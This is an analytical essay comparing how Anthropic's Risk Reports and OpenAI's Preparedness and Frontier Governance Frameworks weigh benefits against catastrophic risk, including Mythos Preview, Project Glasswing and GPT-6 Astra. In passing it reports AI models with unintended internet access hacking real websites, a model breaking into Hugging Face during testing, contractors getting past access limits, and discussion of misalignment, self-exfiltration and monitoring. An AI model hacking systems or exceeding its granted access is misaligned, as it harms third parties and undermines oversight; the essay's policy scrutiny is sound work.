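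Anthropic also counts some of its safety work on both sides of the comparison. Its classifiers against weapons questions help justify its low risk rating, and it lists them again among the benefits as a practice it has published. Counting them twice is legitimate if the benefit is the reduced risk at other companies that adopt them. Anthropic gives no figure for that reduction, so readers can't tell how much of the benefit is separate from the lower risk at Anthropic itself.

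For each threat model, Anthropic assessed both its marginal risk and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It judged both low, so the determination doesn't rely on the argument that competitors would cause the same harm anyway. That judgment also meant the policy did not require the fuller analysis of benefits, and Anthropic deserves some credit for writing four pages on the benefits.

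Anthropic is much less clear about what would have changed the conclusion. It writes that the benefits section may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise, and that it does not want to preserve its frontier position "at all costs". But it does not specify a level of risk that would require larger benefits, or one that no benefit could outweigh.

### August: higher risks, the same verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers events up to 15 July, raised the company's risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 cases and hacked real websites in three of them. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed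 its records after similar problems at OpenAI.

Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap affected roughly 50,000 people. After finding it, Anthropic decided that February's "very low" rating should have been "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading, notes that none of these changes took a rating above "low".

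The February determination had therefore relied on an estimate that was already wrong. Anthropic reached the same conclusion after correcting the estimate, and a news report carried by Webull quotes the same phrase about a societal cost-benefit test. The conclusion may well be right both times, but it has stayed the same through every change in the ratings so far, and Anthropic has not stated what change would alter it.

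The benefits did change in the August list, which Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. As he describes them, the items are actions and policies rather than quantities, and most concern the company's conduct. The first is Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, including the restricted release to defenders, called Project Glasswing, and the long delay before any wider release. Others include refusing to let the government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, supporting state safety laws, publishing its failures and working on the character of its models.

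| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 104 pages | 186 pages |
| Highest risk rating | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |
| Verdict | Passes a cost-benefit test | Passes a cost-benefit test |
| Is cyber defence a listed benefit? | No | Yes, through Project Glasswing |
| Is misuse for cyberattacks a threat model? | No | No |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. In August Anthropic counted helping defenders as a benefit of a model that is very good at finding software flaws, but the risks it weighed against this benefit did not include criminals using such a model to attack. The cybersecurity incidents did affect the misalignment rating, because in those cases the models themselves had misbehaved. Deliberate misuse by people is a different risk, which Anthropic assesses under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December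 2025 and which covers cyber offence. A determination that includes the defensive benefit should also include the risk of deliberate misuse.

### Why a low rating doesn't settle the matter

Anthropic's analysis of risk is far more developed than its analysis of benefits. In August its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, several with sub-claims of their own, followed by a section of limitations and a review of the assessment by Claude. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The total risk is then

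Risk = Σ (probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated),

summed over the three kinds. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, true by definition but of little use unless someone can measure the terms. That is a fair complaint. Still, a critic can take the formula and argue that, say, the third term is too low, because Anthropic has overestimated its chances of stopping a model that copies itself out of the company. Nothing on the benefits side is specific enough to argue with in this way.

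For novel weapons, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to build one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher, which would fit about ten such groups. He thinks the figures are too low, partly because Anthropic believes that attempts are probably already under way.

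The high estimate is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages, and it expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At the high estimate, the probability is a fifth as high and the damage ten times as great, so the expected loss is twice as large, or $400 billion a year if "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. Much of this risk might exist without Claude. But if Anthropic's models accounted for 1% of it, their share would be $4 billion a year, from one threat model whose risk the company rates as low.

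Claude may be worth much more than that to the world. Anthropic could make the case by estimating, even roughly, what its models add to medical research or software security. It has begun to collect such material in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Under the standard it set itself in February, Anthropic would still have to show how much of the gain depends on Claude.

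### What outsiders have checked

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. Its assessment of the February report's section on automated research is a serious check on one of the four risks. METR (2026) published this assessment on 8 May in two versions, one on the report as METR first received it and another on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence for the second version included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public text, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

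METR also reviewed the corresponding section of the August report, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. But their agreement gave Anthropic the right to veto publication or redact the text, so it could have suppressed a damaging conclusion. METR expects different terms in future.

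All three reviews cover sections on risk. Anthropic did not ask METR to judge whether four pages on benefits were enough. When the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the whole report, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should request one next time.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the most detailed outside reading of the benefits Anthropic cited in February. He grants that every decision comes down to weighing risks against benefits, but sees the new determination as a step towards never letting the risks stop a release. He also thinks Anthropic left out its real argument, which is that the main reason for a company like Anthropic to stay at the frontier is to be the first to build very powerful AI, with the money and influence to do it responsibly. He considers discounts and published tools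 minor by comparison.

Mowshowitz then notes that this argument supports Anthropic going fast relative to its competitors, but not the whole industry going faster, which is what happens if competitors respond to each new Claude by speeding up. Anthropic had listed three reasons to think a faster industry makes the world safer and three to think the opposite, and left the question open. Mowshowitz finds the first three unconvincing, including the claim that acceleration preserves the lead of democracies.

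Mowshowitz also objected to the missing cyber category and proposed a section on "Risks Not Considered", where Anthropic would explain each omission, in some cases in just a sentence or two. In August he still found the exclusion of cyber risks odd. The separate compliance framework is a partial answer, since it shows that Anthropic does assess cyber offence, but it doesn't explain why the determination leaves that risk out.

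Mowshowitz also worries that a Risk Report cannot block anything. He relays, and largely accepts, the answer from Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic that staff will write more honestly if a frank admission doesn't automatically halt a product. The August report supports this. In it, Anthropic disclosed the missing classifiers, accidental training on records of deceptive AI behaviour and several other embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet about. The drawback is that the determination comes from a document designed not to stop a release.

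In August, these disclosures improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the reports, but not of the determination. He would rate the misalignment risk "medium", and he remarks that Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about whether its own work passes a cost-benefit test, though he thinks the company does more good than harm. Others are harsher. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement on the company's risk-taking. The statement, led by Hendrycks's own organisation, came out on 18 November, a day before Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion. Because Anthropic has so much at stake, its determination needs to be one that someone else can test.

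### Mythos Preview: defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far higher than its predecessors on many tests. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and another in the video software FFmpeg that 5 million automated tests had missed. According to the Boston Global Forum, the model could sometimes find and exploit a flaw with little or no human help, and Anthropic briefed senior US officials before the release.

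The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force did not require Anthropic to restrict access to the model. It had no threshold for cyberattacks, and its weapons safeguards and duty to delay did not require a limited release. In a later post about a political donation, Anthropic writes that it "chose" to release the model to a limited set of cyber defenders so that trusted users could find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

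Anthropic's argument for Project Glasswing also depended on what other developers would soon be able to do. As quoted by Platformer, the company expected such capabilities to spread before long, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and called the project an urgent attempt to use them for defence. Withholding the model would have wasted the time defenders had to prepare if the capabilities were going to spread anyway, though the case for releasing it at all would have been weaker if that spread were years away. By August, OpenAI had a model approaching its own highest cyber threshold, which supports Anthropic's expectation.

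The defensive benefit explains why Anthropic released the model to anyone, since keeping it inside the company would have been safest in the short run, and the risk explains why Anthropic did not release it to the public. This decision is a better example of weighing than either determination because Anthropic identified a specific benefit, the people who could deliver it and a form of release that suited them. But Anthropic made this judgement outside the policy's thresholds and could have decided differently without breaking any of them.

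Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk analysis that the policy requires for such a model, on the same day as the system card. The next determination on benefits appeared 129 days later, in the August Risk Report.

A small number of contractors also got around the access limits by exploiting a weakness to get a key to Mythos Preview, which let them converse with it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees about biological weapons, but worries more that someone could have used the conversations to train a rival model. An estimate that counts only approved users therefore leaves out part of the risk of a restricted release. On 2 June, according to an archived copy of its home page, Anthropic (2026) extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. These organisations could fix flaws that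 the original partners would never have looked at, but each one also added a place from which access could leak.

### What made a wider release acceptable

By 10 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic had publicly announced Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, and says it chose this form of release because of the model's powerful capabilities. With two configurations, Anthropic can offer the public most of the model's abilities while treating the most dangerous ones separately.

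Anthropic's main assurance about cyber misuse was the strength of its safeguards. After its own staff and outside testers attacked them, Anthropic judged that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That judgment is evidence that residual risk was lower than it would have been with an unprotected model, whether or not defenders had used their head start well.

The head start could have been a second reason, to the extent that people had installed patches since April. Anthropic reports in its *Public Benefit Report* that defenders have found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws with Claude. This is an impressive figure, and the most concrete one the company has given for a defensive benefit. But it counts flaws found rather than patches installed, and other tools might have found some of the same flaws.

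Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their system card describes their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released, and refers to the August report for Anthropic's increased uncertainty about how its models behave in cybersecurity tests. Both the capability and the uncertainty had grown since April, when Anthropic thought it necessary to restrict Mythos Preview. The difference is that Anthropic now had safeguards it trusted, so the main thing for an outsider to check is how good those safeguards are.

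The August report also revealed "Model 2", which Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release to anyone outside the company. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that it may be specialised for Anthropic's own work, or too dangerous to release. Keeping it internal removes the risk of misuse by customers but leaves the risks of theft and misalignment, and defenders elsewhere get no direct use from it. Anthropic protects the model's weights at ASL-3, which does not aim to stop the most capable state attackers.

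## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: benefits in the definitions, risk in the release standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mentions benefits several times, mostly in the opening pages, but its release standard concerns only the risk of severe harm. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not commit in its framework to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. On paper, OpenAI's approach is stricter, because a model's usefulness cannot exempt it from the standard. How strict it is in practice depends on the word "sufficiently" in the standard, which OpenAI doesn't define, and on what the company may do when a rival releases a model first.

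### The version in force

OpenAI published a beta version of the framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. It does not appear to have published a third. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company wrote that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Constantin reports OpenAI's view that the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. Six weeks later OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, and its *Safety* news page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it protects models during research, internal use and external release.

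The delay matters because in version 2 OpenAI expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model that rating for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model. OpenAI has therefore had to apply version 2 to a kind of model for which it had planned to write new rules.

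### Cures and weapons in the same sentence

Version 2 covers three "Tracked Categories" of capability, and OpenAI defines each by both a benefit and a danger. Biological and chemical capabilities can lead to discoveries and cures, but can also make weapons easier to create and use. Cybersecurity capabilities can help protect vulnerable systems, but can also enable large-scale attacks. AI self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI research, can deliver helpful capabilities sooner, but could make AI systems harder to control.

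These definitions are more candid than anything in Anthropic's policy, which never mentions defensive use as a benefit. They have no consequences, though. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
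- The harm would be new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

None of the five criteria depends on a capability's benefits. Defenders could affect the last one, since a harm that society can remedy might not qualify, but that would reduce the risk rather than add a benefit to weigh against it.

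Benefits, or considerations close to them, come up in six places in version 2.

| Place | What OpenAI writes | Effect on a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Highly capable AI brings significant benefits and new risks | None |
| Definitions of the categories | Cures, protection of vulnerable systems, helpful capabilities sooner | None |
| Purpose of the framework | Safeguards allow people to enjoy the beneficial uses safely | None directly |
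| Table of thresholds | The categories include biological research and cyberdefence; OpenAI should contribute to cyberdefence tools and pandemic preparedness | None; these are separate tasks |
| Instructions to the Safety Advisory Group | Further measures should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk | May affect the choice of safeguards |
| Change log | Reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability | None |

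The framework instructs the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that oversees it, to prefer the safeguard that interferes less with the model's use when two safeguards would both reduce the risk enough. This is a sensible way to give benefits some weight while keeping a limit on risk, because usefulness affects the choice only among safeguards that are already acceptable.

Version 2 partly passes the explicit test. OpenAI presents benefits as a general aim but doesn't link them to any decision about whether to release a model. A sentence stating that OpenAI does not weigh benefits in that decision would have been enough for a full pass.

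### The thresholds and the release standard

A model reaches a High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a Critical threshold when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. For biology, High means giving people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. For cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or if it automates both finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

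Neither threshold takes benefits into account. A model that halved the time needed to develop a vaccine would still be rated High if it also gave novices enough help with a weapon to meet the threshold. The cyber threshold leaves some room for defensive tools, since a model that could find flaws but not exploit them would not meet its second condition. OpenAI explains this threshold by the danger of upsetting the balance between attack and defence, but a model meets it by having the ability, regardless of how much defenders gain.

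OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether they do based on the model's capability level, the threat model, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have deployed. Benefits are not one of these factors, so in the notation used earlier, the rule is that R must not exceed C, with no B and no published value for C.

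Like any standard that only limits risk, OpenAI's release standard does not require the company to show that a release is worthwhile. A model with few benefits can therefore be released on the same terms as one that would transform medicine.

For a Critical model, the same standard applies during development. OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule makes no exception for a model with large benefits, such as the ability to repair hospital software worldwide. This is the firmest rule in the framework, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard. Version 2 does not specify how demanding that standard must be, so the rule does more to ensure time for deliberation than to limit the eventual risk.

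### Restricted access as a safeguard

In practice, the framework allows for defensive use mainly through what OpenAI calls "trust-based access". Version 2 recognises three arguments that a malicious user will not cause severe harm with a model. The first is that users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and resists attempts to trick it. The second is that monitoring will catch malicious users before they do too much damage. The third, trust-based access, is that the people who get the model will not use it in a way that presents a risk of severe harm.

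OpenAI requires at least one of these arguments to deal adequately with every plausible known route to severe harm. Trust alone could therefore be enough for a security team to receive a version with fewer refusals, even though the same version would fail the standard if it were open to everyone. The Safety Advisory Group can also recommend "alternative deployment conditions" when it finds the planned safeguards inadequate, so a model that is not ready for the public can still be released to a restricted group.

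To establish trust, OpenAI suggests identity checks, existing customer relationships and measures that stop banned users from opening new accounts. It can also limit how much each customer uses the model, or widen access in stages and watch for abuse. These measures all concern how likely a customer is to misuse the model. The framework has no criterion for how much good the customer would do, whereas Anthropic proposed in 2024 to judge partners on both. Under version 2, a company that protects a power grid and a company that protects a video game have the same claim to access if they are equally trustworthy. OpenAI may well prefer the company that protects the grid, but the framework does not call for that preference.

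OpenAI instead explains in its public statements why it wants defenders to have such models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it argues that advanced cyber models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI goes further and says it expects models to soon do most security work, including defence against other models. This treats defensive use as a reduction in risk (R) rather than an increase in benefit (B), which is reasonable for models that protect OpenAI's own systems, provided the company can show that they work.

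Restricting access addresses the risk from malicious users but not the risk from a misaligned model, which could cause harm while working for an honest customer. Under the framework, OpenAI requires different arguments for misalignment, such as evidence that the model follows instructions or that people and other AI systems reliably oversee what it does. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing and involved no untrustworthy customer.

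### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee), which makes the decisions. The group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose changes. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group.

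OpenAI's leadership can accept "any residual risks" and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary.

Benefits could have a large effect on leadership's decision without anyone recording it. OpenAI lists the factors that the advisory group must consider but gives no such list for leadership. A chief executive who thought the group too cautious about a medically valuable model could accept the risk and release it. The release standard would still apply in principle, but the chief executive would also judge whether the model met it. The committee could object, though version 2 does not require its approval before a release, even for a Critical model.

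Such a decision would probably leave some evidence. OpenAI documents the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. OpenAI also publishes its own reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise it. It does not promise to tell the public when leadership has overruled the group.

There is also some doubt about whether the team that does the underlying work still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. The dispute matters more than an ordinary reorganisation would because an advisory group depends on the quality of the reports it receives.

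Outside review under version 2 is mostly optional. OpenAI will work with third parties to test capabilities or safeguards if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and suitable testers are available, and the advisory group may ask for independent expert opinions. Version 2 partly passes the checkable test because it provides for this review and includes a promise to publish reasoning.

OpenAI has since gone beyond what the framework's text sets out. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They could examine much of what the release standard depends on.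 Their remit doesn't include benefits, but this is a smaller gap than it was in the reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, because OpenAI's standard doesn't rely on a claim about benefits.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. This clause is based on marginal risk and doesn't mention benefits. Benefits are still the most likely motive for using it, since OpenAI would have little reason to loosen safeguards that didn't reduce usefulness or revenue.

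Before making any change, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. That is stricter than Anthropic's old clause, which also applied when a competitor was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's requirement limits when it can act but not how far it can then go. The adjustment must, however, stay within the capability area concerned, so a rival's reckless release of a cyber model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

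OpenAI must also judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. This is the only condition that limits the size of the adjustment by its effect on the world, but Version 2 doesn't specify whether the increase should be measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose that all other sources of risk add up to 10 units, and that OpenAI's model adds 1 unit with full safeguards or 3 with looser ones. Loosening them raises the total from 11 to 13, an increase of 18%. If a rival then releases a model that adds 20 units, the same step raises the total from 31 to 33, an increase of about 6%, though it still adds 2 units. In relative terms, the condition therefore becomes easier to meet the more dangerous the rival's model is, while in absolute terms the rival makes no difference.

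OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This requirement does not limit the new level of safeguards, but it may discourage the company from using the clause lightly, and it gives outsiders something to examine. OpenAI does not specify whether the acknowledgement must come before the release or how detailed it must be.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The rival's safeguards therefore set the minimum. If the rival had none, refusing a few requests would be enough. The condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it would stop OpenAI from matching or undercutting the worst developer. But companies could still weaken their safeguards gradually, with each staying slightly more protective than the one below.

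The clause therefore contains one substantive limit on added risk, a minimum level of safeguards that depends on the rival's, and a duty of disclosure. It is better than an unconditional exemption, and better than the clause in Anthropic's 2.x policies because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Version 2 only partly passes the bounded test, even if "sufficiently minimize" is read generously as a ceiling.

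OpenAI may not need the special clause. The advisory group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. If a dangerous rival model is on the market, the group could factor in the higher baseline and approve weaker safeguards as sufficient. On a literal reading, it could do this without acknowledging it publicly or showing that OpenAI's protections were stronger than the rival's. OpenAI may intend the clause to govern all such cases, but it doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together.

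### From "medium" to "sufficiently minimize"

The 2023 beta version had a clearer limit. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each risk category, before and after safeguards. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue to develop only those that scored "high" or below. Benefits played no part in the scores, so the limit was a ceiling in the sense used here and applied however useful a model was.

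OpenAI said it dropped the terms "low" and "medium" in version 2 because it hadn't been using them in practice. It also stopped rerunning the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, a method it rightly called "flawed." A model that refuses every dangerous question will do badly on such a test, but anyone who gets around the refusals can still use its full capability. The test also doesn't measure protections outside the model, such as identity checks and bans.

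Under the new method, staff identify each way severe harm could occur, match it to safeguards, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. They collect the results in a Safeguards Report, along with their assessment of the residual risk. This is a much better way to study safeguards, but OpenAI adopted it in place of a crude limit and did not state a new one. It could have kept a ceiling, for instance by stating how much residual risk is too much.

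Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety policies of AI companies, made a related criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found version 2 clearer than the beta about how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. But he objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

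The level of assurance greatly affects how much risk remains. For example, if testers attack a model's safeguards 300 times and fail every time, OpenAI can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts would succeed, assuming the tests are independent and resemble real attacks. At a success rate of 1 in 100, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. At that lower rate, the attacker's chance over 100 tries would be about 1%. Either test result might count as "sufficient" under version 2.

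Stein-Perlman was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. In version 2, cybersecurity is the only category for which OpenAI's table requires safeguards against a misaligned model at the High level. For AI self-improvement, the table requires only security controls at that level. If OpenAI sets the cybersecurity threshold too high, the safeguards against a misaligned model will also start too late.

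OpenAI says it made the standard stricter, promising in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising the risks. The framework partly supports this. The advisory group must be "confident" in the safeguards before it recommends release, and an appendix suggests ways to test them, such as measuring how much effort an attack takes or how quickly staff close a known loophole. But OpenAI describes these tests as illustrations, gives no passing scores, and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. The new requirements make staff examine and document more, but they don't resolve Stein-Perlman's objection, which is about how good the results must be.

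A more persuasive defence comes from what OpenAI has since written about safety cases. In September 2026 it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. That difficulty is a fair reason not to publish a precise probability of disaster, which might suggest false accuracy. It is a weaker reason to withhold the effectiveness levels that version 2 already requires staff to set for individual safeguards. OpenAI could publish those levels, except any that would help an attacker.

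### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The policy applies relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, to these legal duties. It is broader in places, covering risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas the older framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The new policy also includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm.

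OpenAI did not lower its descriptions of dangerous capability to match. The second and third tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons repeat the old High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. It is therefore unclear how the tiers would identify a model that falls below the old High threshold but could contribute to an attack that kills 60 people.

OpenAI decides whether to accept a residual risk by considering the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient for that level of risk. It also reviews the tiers and adds "appropriate safety margins". For example, it may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. These margins matter because safeguards that depend on a capability rating fail if the rating is too low. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging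 Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

Benefits play no part in this test. They appear only in the introduction, where OpenAI repeats that capable models bring significant benefits and new risks. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures. It quantifies neither "acceptable" nor "sufficiently". Nothing in its list of considerations suggests that a more useful model would get a higher risk limit, but the policy doesn't rule this out either, so it does no better than the older one on the explicit test.

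The new *Frontier Governance Framework* has no competitor clause. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework* because a rival had released a dangerous model, it would still have to find the residual risk acceptable under the new framework for any model that framework covers. This could make the *Preparedness Framework*'s competitor clause harder to use, unless OpenAI considered the rival's model when deciding what risk was acceptable.

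OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This is useful because if OpenAI wrote, for instance, that its case depended on no one finding a general way around its classifiers, an outsider could tell when the case had failed. Anthropic has not stated what would change the conclusion of its Risk Reports. OpenAI commits to publishing details of its assessments when it launches a model, but not specifically those conditions.

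## OpenAI's Astra: releasing a model rated Critical for cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after it first warned that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and two days after it confirmed the rating. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level, so the release is the best evidence of how the company applies its framework to its most dangerous models. OpenAI justified the general release by citing the strength of its safeguards. It mentioned the benefits to defenders mainly to argue that vetted security teams should get versions that refuse less.

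### From a suspicion to a rating

OpenAI published its warning on 7 August, the day after its staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical capability. The framework applies its release standard to a Critical model even during development, and requires development to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. While the rating was still uncertain, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

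The pause was partial, and Astra was only one of its causes. After the July incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks while it secured its research systems. OpenAI said on 18 August that some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls while many other workloads waited, and that safety and alignment research had priority among those waiting. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the new monitoring raises a top-priority alert about it and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

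OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating. By then it had put its new requirements in place, so the order of events fits the framework's rule. But OpenAI wrote those requirements and judged for itself that it had met them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence for the rating. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. OpenAI gave this result little weight because some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead.

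The stronger evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and then supervised it only to ensure safety and validate its results. After 29 hours, Astra had found new flaws in a widely used browser and taken control of the computer running it. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the affected maintainers but did not name the products because some users might not have installed the fixes.

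Irregular, an outside lab that tests AI systems for offensive cyber capabilities, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as before. But it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which are central to OpenAI's definition of Critical. The rating depended mainly on tests by OpenAI, which rated the model more dangerous than Irregular's results alone would support. OpenAI deserves credit for that, although a Critical rating is also a sign to security customers that the model is very capable.

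### The case for release

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, using its framework's wording. It had considered that a malicious user could direct the model to attack, or that the model could cause such harm by acting without authorisation. Its catastrophic scenarios were a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems costing billions of dollars.

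For each scenario, OpenAI assessed how far Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. In the notation used earlier, this is an estimate of R from the attacker's side. As OpenAI describes it, the estimate doesn't subtract attacks that defenders might prevent by using Astra to patch their software first. This is cautious and avoids counting the same patches twice, as both a reduction in risk and a benefit.

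OpenAI relied on several layers of protection against malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers then screen the requests Astra doesn't refuse, and some of them monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and it applies a stricter version of Astra's refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement what refusal rate it had required, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% is enough.

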